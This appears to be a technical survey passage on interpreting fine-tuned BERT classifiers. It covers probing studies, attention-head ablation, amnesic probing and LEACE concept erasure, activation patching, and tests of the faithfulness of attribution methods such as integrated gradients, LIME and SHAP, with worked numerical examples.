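Interventions test whether a classifier's output depends on the information that probes can read from its encoder's vectors. Most probing results describe encoders before fine-tuning, so it helps to know first how much of that information remains afterward.

### What fine-tuning changes

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, ran the same edge probes on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on question answering, dependency parsing or MNLI, a large inference dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the probes' F1 score on pre-trained BERT and the change in points after each kind of fine-tuning. For comparison, the last column gives the change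 when the probe gets only the embedding layer, which holds no context.

| Property | Pre-trained BERT | Tuned on MNLI | Tuned on questions | Tuned on parsing | Embedding layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −9.0 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −24.1 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −15.6 |
| Entity types | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −6.6 |
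| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −6.6 |
| Noun relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −20.7 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so the MNLI classifier shows a clear loss only for constituents. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't erase the grammatical information in BERT. This surprised them because error analyses had shown that such classifiers often rely on simple cues such as word overlap.

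Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, found larger losses. They fine-tuned ten BERT-base classifiers to tell from one sentence of an English essay whether the writer's native language was Italian or another language, with a different alternative for each classifier. They used linear probes on the CLS vector at every layer to estimate 68 features of a sentence, such as its length, the depth of its parse tree and the share of determiners. The probes were less accurate after fine-tuning, mainly in the upper layers. At the last layer, the correlation between predicted and true vocabulary variety fell by 0.075 in the Korean–Italian classifier and by 0.20 in the Spanish–Italian one.

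The losses tended to be larger for languages close to Italian, which were also harder to distinguish from it (accuracy was 70% for Spanish and 86% for Korean). Miaschi and colleagues suggest that the classifiers for these closer languages need more task-specific information and store it at the expense of general information about language. That is plausible, but most of the individual drops were not statistically significant.

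The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because edge probes can draw on a mixture of all the layers, so the lower layers can make up for a loss at the top. Merchant and colleagues also used structural probes, which use one layer at a time, and found small drops in the MNLI and question-answering models. The drops appeared particularly at the last layer, which is the only one that a classification head uses.

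To measure which layers move, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They ran the same 5,000 tokens through the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model, computed the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each model, and correlated the two lists:

similarity = corr( cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), cos(h′ᵢ, h′ⱼ) ) over all pairs i < j,

where h is a token's vector at some layer before fine-tuning and h′ its vector afterwards. The result is 1 if fine-tuning leaves all the angles between tokens as they were. For the MNLI classifier it was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. Question answering changed little up to layer 7 and a good deal above it, while parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards.

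These measurements used sentences from Wikipedia. On MNLI's own sentence pairs, the vectors moved considerably more, so 0.84 understates how far fine-tuning changed the texts it was meant for. (Whether this affects accuracy on unfamiliar texts is a separate question.)

Fine-tuning can also change a layer when the task doesn't require it. Merchant and colleagues therefore froze the lower layers and fine-tuned only the upper ones. Accuracy on MNLI held up well until the freezing reached the last two layers. They also removed the upper layers, and a BERT with only its first three to six layers (the paper gives both numbers) came close to the full model's accuracy. They infer that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing. Depth seems to have mattered more in Tzach, Gross and colleagues' *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025), where accuracy on two other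 classification tasks rose along the layers of a six-layer BERT.

Attention patterns show a similar result. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, compared each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks. The last two layers changed most on all but one task. A copy of BERT that they fine-tuned from random weights scored 80.5% on the sentiment of film reviews and 61% on MNLI, compared with 92% and 78.6% for the pre-trained version. So a classifier can learn a good part of the sentiment task from the labels alone.

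### How the labels move apart

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines what happens to the vectors' geometry, which probing accuracy doesn't show. Its method sorts a dataset's vectors into clusters that each contain a single label and span regions that must not overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, the vectors for at least one label are split among several clusters.

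One task was to sort sentences into 50 categories. In BERT-base, the CLS vectors formed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards. The accuracy of a small network trained on the vectors rose from 85.2% to 90.4%. In a two-layer BERT with 4.4 million parameters, the number of clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%.

Fine-tuning pushed the labels further apart on the other four tasks, even though BERT-base already separated them. Zhou and Srikumar conjecture that wider gaps allow more possible boundaries between labels, making the boundary the classifier learns more likely to work on new texts.

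One study tested this by fine-tuning on one task and probing for another. The target task was to label the meaning of a preposition, such as place or time.

| BERT-base fine-tuned on | Average change in distance between labels | Accuracy on preposition meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition meanings | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| A closely related preposition task | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.2 |

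A part-of-speech tagger has to treat all prepositions alike, and training a model for this task made its representations of their different meanings more similar. Fine-tuning can therefore make a property harder to read from the model when the new task calls for ignoring it.

The rearrangement is limited, though. In BERT-base, the distances between labels after fine-tuning correlated with the original distances at more than 0.5, even in the higher layers. Zhou and Srikumar also found one case in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 85.1%, for a small BERT on preposition meanings. The training and test vectors had drifted unusually far apart there, but one case isn't enough to show that this caused the drop.

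### Encoding what the task does not need

Miaschi and colleagues found that their probes were more accurate on sentences that the fine-tuned classifiers labelled correctly than on sentences that the classifiers mislabelled, and concluded that the linguistic information improves the predictions. The evidence is only a correlation, since some sentences may be more ordinary and therefore easier for both the probe and the classifier. The difference also appeared when the probes were applied to the pre-trained model, which had not yet learned the task.

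Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether an encoder stores only what its task requires. If it does, a property that is useless for the task should be hard for a probe to detect. They trained one model on the 69,652 MNLI training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help it classify the pairs. They trained a second model on an equally large random sample of MNLI, and probed both for tense on separate data containing past and present sentences.

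The models were older and simpler than BERT, mostly recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions. In one of them, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on the random sample, compared with 50% for guessing. Experiments on whether the subject or object was singular had much the same result. The probe's training and test data shared none of the verbs and nouns that indicated the answer, so the probe could not have memorised them.

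Part of the explanation is that the models started from pre-trained word vectors. With random word vectors, tense accuracy fell to about 63%, but was again nearly the same in both models. BERT-style classifiers inherit far more from pre-training, so they probably hold even more information that their task doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work.

The past-tense set must have contained some present-tense sentences, because the parser that sorted the sentences by tense matched the usual labels only 89% of the time. A test with artificial strings avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random, which made it irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance. It was less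 accurate on smaller networks, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant detail.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. Later layers can't use a property that is absent from the vectors, but they don't necessarily use one that is present.

### Switching off attention heads

One of the simplest interventions is to disable part of the network. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled each of the 144 attention heads in a fine-tuned BERT-base, one at a time. They set the head's attention weight on every token to 1/L, where L is the length of the text in tokens, so that the head averaged over the whole text instead of selecting particular tokens.

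On every task, disabling certain heads raised accuracy and disabling others lowered it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on a test of sentence similarity to 1.2 points on recognising paraphrases. Disabling all twelve heads in the first layer raised the score on RTE, a small inference dataset, by 3.2 points. On the two larger inference tasks, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

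The gains are less impressive than they sound. The RTE validation set has 277 examples, so 3.2 points is about nine of them. Kovaleva and colleagues also report the best result out of 144 heads or 12 layers, and the largest of many small random changes will usually look like an improvement. Selection can't explain all of the gains, since disabling a random head raised the score on average for both RTE and paraphrases. But the safer conclusion, which Kovaleva and colleagues also draw, is that BERT-base has more heads than these tasks require.

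Ablation is more informative when researchers already have a hypothesis about what a head does. In pre-trained BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that linked words to their semantic roles, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head after fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on any task. The researchers infer that fine-tuned BERT doesn't rely on this information. However, they disabled only one of the two heads at a time, and another head could supply the same information when one is missing.

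The experiment also identified two heads that were important for both RTE and sentence similarity. Both heads put high weights on words that appeared in both sentences of a pair, so the two classifiers were probably comparing the sentences word by word. A reader could have guessed this from the attention maps alone, but the ablation showed that accuracy depended on these heads.

### Amnesic probing

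Disabling a head usually removes more than one property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing one property from the vectors and leaving the rest alone. If the model then performs worse, it was using that property.

They removed the property with iterative null-space projection. It starts with a linear probe trained to predict, say, parts of speech. The probe has a weight vector for every label, and these are the directions along which it reads the property. For one such direction w, scaled to length 1, the projection is

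h′ = h − (w·h)w.

If the vector is h = (3, 1) and the probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·h = 2.6, and removing the component along w gives h′ = h − 2.6w = (1.44, −1.08). Since w·h′ = 0, this probe can no longer detect the property in the vector. A newly trained probe may still find it along another direction. The procedure therefore trains another probe on the projected vectors, removes its directions too, and repeats until a new probe scores within a point of always guessing the most common label.

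Removing many directions would damage any model, whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control and compared the two drops in performance.

They applied the method to BERT-base's original task of predicting words. In the main experiment, the model's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict, and its accuracy without modification was 94%. The vectors came from the last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The table gives all accuracies in per cent.

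| Property | Labels | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 41 | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 45 | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 12 | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity types | 19 | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
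| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are a clear example of a property that BERT's last layer encodes but its output doesn't need. A probe can locate the start of a phrase far better than chance, yet removing that information doesn't harm word prediction. The output does need coarse part-of-speech information, because removing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing the same number of random directions.

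The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 also makes accuracy collapse. Removing the dependency directions lowers accuracy by only five points more. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words to be predicted, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal, so that version of the test provides no evidence about dependency labels.

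Across the six properties, probe accuracy hardly correlated with the damage done by removal (rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probing accuracy does not mean that the model uses the information. Their examples support this, and one good example would be enough to show it. The correlation adds little, because a fairly strong relationship could go undetected with only six data points, and the number of directions removed differed greatly between properties.

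Removing part-of-speech information affected some words much more than others, a difference that an average over all words would hide. When the words were masked, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often predicted a noun or verb where a function word belonged. For example, it replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say", and "a" with "final".

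Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from lower layers, then ran the remaining layers as usual. With unmasked words, probes on later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information removed from any of the first seven layers, scoring only 6 to 13 points below normal. After removal from the upper layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers, which are nonlinear, may still be able to use what remains. The projection also left the special tokens unchanged, so later layers may have obtained some of the information from CLS.

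Removing coarse part-of-speech information damaged word prediction most at layer 11, although probes could read that information with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues' pipeline account places parts of speech in the early layers. The two findings are compatible because a property can first become readable at one layer while the output depends on it most at another.

These experiments used a pre-trained model that predicts words, so their results don't carry over directly to fine-tuned classifiers. To test whether a toxicity classifier uses dialect, a researcher could apply the same procedure to its CLS vector, run the classification head and compare the labels before and after, though the result would hold only for that classifier.

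### When the probe removes the wrong thing

Amnesic probing assumes that the directions a probe finds are the ones that encode the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this is often false. A probe is trained to predict labels, so it will use any feature that helps, including features that belong to the main task. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough to predict the property perfectly.

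An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how. The first entry encodes whether a sentence contains a negation. The second encodes whether it contradicts another sentence, which is what the classifier has to predict. The sign of each entry gives the right answer. In most texts the signs match, giving the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). In a few they differ, and the first entry has a larger magnitude, giving (3, −1) and (−3, 1).

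A probe for negation could classify every example correctly using the first entry alone, with the nearest points at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But many linear probes, including the support vector machines that Elazar and colleagues used, are trained to make this distance, the margin, as large as possible. Giving both entries equal weight increases it to 1.41, so training produces a probe whose direction is half negation and half contradiction.

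Projecting out this direction has the following effect:

| Vector before | Vector after one projection |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The projection removes information about both negation and contradiction from the common texts, but negation can still be read from the rare ones. A classifier that used only the second entry now depends on a number that mixes the two, so the removal has made it more sensitive to negation. A second round of projection would delete what remains, including everything the classifier needs, whereas deleting only the first entry would have solved the problem in one step.

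Kumar and colleagues also analyse adversarial removal, in which developers train an encoder to do its task while making a probe fail. They conclude that it has similar problems. They tested both approaches on synthetic text, MNLI and collections of tweets. The methods did not fully remove the concepts and, in the worst cases, destroyed the features the main task required.

A loss of accuracy after amnesic probing may therefore mean either that the model used the property or that the probe's directions contained something else the model used. A control that removes random directions can't rule out the second explanation, because those directions are unlikely to coincide with the features that matter to the task.

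Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. After the removal, they gave the model each word's correct tag as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If the projection had removed only parts of speech, adding the tags should restore accuracy. Accuracy on unmasked words recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech and 93% for fine ones, but only to 74% for dependency labels. The coarse result is good evidence that the information lost was mainly the tags themselves. Retraining the output layer without the tags would show how much of the recovery came from the retraining itself.

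A null result is easier to interpret. If removing information about phrase boundaries, and anything entangled with it, doesn't hurt performance, then the classifier's output doesn't depend on the linearly readable form of either.

### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated probes with a single formula. It rests on a condition called linear guardedness: no linear predictor of a concept does better than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. "Better" refers here to any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every label, or equivalently when

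Cov(h′, Z) = 0,

where h′ is the edited vector and Z the concept's label. There is no need to train a probe and hope that it finds every direction.

Many edits satisfy the condition, including the useless one that turns every vector into zeros. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change, among all edits that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it is

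h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (h − μ).

Here μ is the mean of the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula first subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions (the plus sign marks an inverse that skips directions with no variation). P then picks out the directions that correlate with the concept. The last step undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original vector.

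For a concept with K labels, P needs to remove at most K − 1 directions. That is at most 40 directions for 41 dependency labels, where iterative projection removed 738, and at most 11 for 12 coarse parts of speech, where it removed 264. The random-direction control would therefore do much less damage.

The formula doesn't require labels for the texts it is later applied to. When labels are available, an even smaller edit is possible, which Belrose and colleagues call Oracle LEACE:

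h′ = h − Σ_hZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]).

For ordinary categories, this means subtracting the average vector of the token's category and adding the average vector of all tokens. A noun's vector loses what nouns have in common on average but keeps what distinguishes it from other nouns.

The guarantee concerns only averages, and two groups with the same average can have different distributions, so a classifier can still flag them at different rates. Suppose a linear score gives three texts by one group −1, −1 and 2, and three by another group 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a classifier that flags positive scores would flag one text from the first group and two from the second. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a related point about measures based on ranking. It also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each task label, since two groups can have equal averages overall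 and still differ, for example, among toxic comments.

A more serious problem is that non-linear networks can recover information that LEACE does not remove. If one label's vectors lie in a tight ball and another's form a shell around it, their averages coincide and LEACE does not change them, but a small network could tell them apart by their distance from the centre. Encoder layers are also non-linear, so LEACE is safest when applied to the final CLS vector, which is followed only by a linear head. Applying it at layer 5 does not guarantee that layers 6 to 12 cannot recover the information, and Elazar and colleagues observed such recovery in their experiments with iterative projection.

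LEACE does not settle the dispute about use either. If negation and contradiction are correlated in the data, erasing negation also removes some information about contradiction. SPLINCE, a later variant, erases the concept while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats the two methods as special cases of one framework, with SPLINCE adding the covariance constraint. This constraint protects task information, so if the classifier's accuracy stays the same after SPLINCE, the constraint may be the reason. An analyst would learn more about what the original classifier used by running both methods and comparing how each changes the predicted labels.

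### Patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching changes the value of a property instead of removing the property, as erasure does. A researcher runs the classifier on two texts, such as "The soup was cold" and "The soup was lovely", copies a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the label changes. Because the copied vector comes from a real text, it is more likely to resemble the next layer's usual input than a zeroed or projected vector is. Patching also doesn't require training a probe. But the two texts may differ in more than the property of interest, and the copied vector carries all the differences.

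Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts used this kind of exchange in 2020 on inference classifiers, including a fine-tuned BERT. Every poodle is a dog, so "not a dog" implies "not a poodle", because negation reverses the direction of the inference. They tested whether some place inside the network stored the relation between the two nouns, by checking whether swapping its contents changed the answer as this reasoning predicts. They found that this held only partly, on a subset of the examples.

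Circuit analysis extends patching to many components at once to find a small set of heads and layers that accounts for a behaviour. Sparse autoencoders address a different limitation of probing, that researchers must choose the property in advance. An autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for and can switch it off to test its effect.

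The best-known results with these methods come from generative models. In their history of the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention BERT mainly in connection with studies of attention and probing. The circuits they mention include one that identifies who receives an object in a sentence and others that do arithmetic in toy models. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues also note that retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. This weakness would affect any use on classifiers.

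Findings about generative models may not hold for encoder classifiers, where attention runs in both directions and the output is a label instead of the next word. The small number of labels makes an intervention easier to score. For the five-star classifier, an analyst could patch a single head and record how much the probability of each rating changes. This measure is more sensitive than accuracy and doesn't require a correct label for the text.

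## Explanations of single predictions and tests of their faithfulness

When a classifier flags a comment as toxic, its writer and the moderator may want to know which words were responsible. Attribution methods give each word a score for its contribution to the prediction. An explanation is plausible if the high scores fall on words a reader would have picked. It is faithful only if the scores reflect what the classifier computed, and a reader can't judge that by looking at them.

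Explanation methods can disagree badly about the same prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a score in between. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on actors' names would not know what to conclude from these scores.

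### Four ways to score a two-word review

Take the review "Not bad" and a classifier that estimates the probability that a review is positive. Suppose it gives these probabilities when one or both words are hidden behind mask tokens (the numbers are invented):

| Words left in the text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 |
| Only "not" | 0.30 |
| Only "bad" | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

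Attention weights are the easiest scores to get, since the classifier computes them anyway. The classification head uses only the CLS vector, so an analyst might take the last layer's weights from CLS to each word and average them over the twelve heads. For the input "not bad", that might give 0.2 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", with the other 0.3 going to the special tokens. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a word counted for or against the label. The weight on "bad" also doesn't belong strictly to that word, because by the last layer the vector at "bad" already contains information from "not". *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that attention operates in several layers and that its input isn't necessarily the model's input.

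Integrated gradients uses derivatives instead. The gradient for a word measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's embedding. When a classifier is already nearly certain, this response can be close to zero even for a decisive word. The method therefore averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a row of mask tokens, to the real text:

score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m.

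Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i, bᵢ is the baseline embedding at the same position, f is the classifier's output, ∇ᵢ f is its gradient for word i, and m is the number of steps.

To see this with numbers, replace each embedding by a single number that runs from 0 (masked) to 1 (the real word), with u for "not" and v for "bad". The simplest formula that fits all four probabilities is

f(u, v) = 0.5 − 0.2u − 0.4v + 0.9uv.

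On the path, u and v both equal t, which rises from 0 to 1. The derivative for "not" is −0.2 + 0.9t. It rises from −0.2 to 0.7, and its average, 0.25, is the word's score. The derivative for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.9t, which averages 0.05, the score for that word. The two scores add up to 0.30, the difference between the review's 0.80 and the baseline's 0.50.

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It masks random subsets of the words, records the output for each version and fits a linear formula to the results, with more weight on versions that are closer to the original. The coefficients are the scores. If the full review has a weight of 1, the two versions with one masked word have ½ each and the empty version has ¼, the best fit is

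0.10 + 0.40 × "not" + 0.20 × "bad",

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if masked. The formula gives 0.70 for the full review, although the classifier gave 0.80. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, list this among LIME's weaknesses: its scores need not add up to the model's actual output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. If words are added to an empty text one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word is added, averaged over every possible order.

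| Order | Change due to "not" | Change due to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" first, then "bad" | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = +0.50 |
| "Bad" first, then "not" | 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average | +0.25 | +0.05 |

For a text of n words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other words and v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. A nine-word review has 512 such versions and a 200-word review has more than 10⁶⁰, so the exact calculation is out of reach for most texts. SHAP, the usual way of applying the idea, relies on estimates. Palikhe and colleagues add that it is unclear how best to remove a word, and the scores depend on that choice.

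The Shapley values match the integrated gradients here only because the made-up formula is simple. In a real encoder, the integration path passes through embeddings that correspond to no word, and the two methods can differ considerably. Neither pair of numbers shows that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", which is the main thing to know about this review.

### The dispute over attention

By 2019, researchers commonly presented attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights do explain predictions. They used recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer just before the output.

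Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients and with the change in output after leaving a word out, two other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, attention's average rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.37 with gradients and 0.3 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both were around 0.1. When they replaced the recurrent layers with one that processed every word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the low correlations arise because attention weights apply to vectors that may already contain information from the whole text, while a heatmap displays the weights over single words.

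Next they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network's prediction was the same. One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

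Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the network that computes the attention weights, and had searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output the same, and it isn't surprising that alternatives exist.

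Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention can explain a model's predictions. In one, they trained the network with equal attention on every word. This lowered F1 by less than one point on the two news datasets, so learned attention was barely needed there and could hardly explain the predictions. In another, they retrained the ordinary network from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. Attention was fairly stable on sentences from film reviews but varied a lot on hospital notes of patients without diabetes.

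They also trained a complete adversary, a network that imitates the original's outputs while moving its attention as far away as possible. Its training loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where the first term is the difference between the two networks' outputs, the second is the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets the balance. Such adversaries exist. On film reviews, one had an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, with clearly different attention. But the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

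In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from elsewhere. The table gives this network's F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
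| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped another network on every dataset, while the adversary's usually harmed it, so trained attention is not arbitrary. The comparison is slightly unfair for diabetes, because the adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.690 there, but the film results don't have this problem. However, helping another network doesn't show that the weights explain the original network's predictions. They come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they may help by passing on context as well as by marking important words.

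The two sides ended up close. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention as one plausible explanation among several.

Neither study used BERT, so the result may not apply to it. However, the mixing that Jain and Wallace blame is more extensive in BERT, which has twelve layers of attention. There are also 144 heads to choose from, and Kovaleva and colleagues could disable many of them one at a time without lowering accuracy. An attention map shows how one head combined the vectors it received, so any claim about the importance of words needs separate evidence. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova ask why anyone who wants faithful word scores should start from attention when other methods were designed to produce them.

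### Deleting the top words, or keeping only them

The most common tests of faithfulness edit the text according to the explanation and run the classifier again. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, made two such measures standard. For a predicted label with probability p,

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-scored words),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-scored words alone).

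A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the important words should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to support the prediction. Researchers usually average each score over several cut-offs, such as the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. *ERASER* also contains passages that people marked as evidence for the right answer, and researchers can test an explanation's plausibility by checking how well it agrees with them.

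For "Not bad", integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values all rank "not" first. Deleting "not" lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.80 to 0.10, a comprehensiveness score of 0.70. Keeping only "not" lowers it to 0.30, a sufficiency score of 0.50. The explanation does well on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but poorly on sufficiency, where lower is better, because the prediction depends on the combination of the two words.

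*Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, 2026) reports a deletion test on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Deleting the words with the highest SHAP scores consistently gave better faithfulness results than deleting those with the most attention. This supports the case against using attention as an explanation in encoders, but the test favours SHAP because SHAP also computes its scores by removing words.

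### The trouble with masked text

A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary reviews has not been trained on reviews full of mask tokens. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and replaced its words with the unknown-word token, starting with those the explanation scored highest. The probability of "positive" fell to 72% after "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were replaced, then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. The label never changed, even though the explanation had picked sensible words.

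They tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks, masking tokens in order of importance until the label changed. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of tokens masked when the label changed, so a high score means that masking a few tokens was enough to change it. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for BERT, then for RoBERTa.

| Task | Macro-F1 | Fidelity | Texts whose label never changed |
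|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| Toxic news comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

On Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. BERT's label changed for 91% of the texts, so it must have labelled many harmless comments toxic once enough words were missing. RoBERTa's label mostly stayed the same, which seems the better behaviour even though it results in a lower fidelity score.

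Crothers and colleagues also measured how far the vectors of masked texts lay from the average vector of the original dataset. The distance grew with masking in every case. They think this likely caused the erratic results, although they didn't test the link directly. They advise using masking scores to compare explanations of one classifier, but not to rank classifiers by how interpretable they are. An earlier study had ranked classifiers this way and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

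In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the problem affects single classifiers too, because the training data never taught the classifier what to do with masked text. Its output on such text therefore depends largely on accidents such as the random seed. They are not convinced by the usual objection to deletion tests, that a drop in confidence could come from lost information or from unfamiliar input, since for one trained classifier the deletion clearly did cause the drop. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Every explanation by masking then compares a word with a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The score for "lovely" would depend partly on whatever the classifier happens to output for that token, which is not what people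 expect an explanation to tell them.

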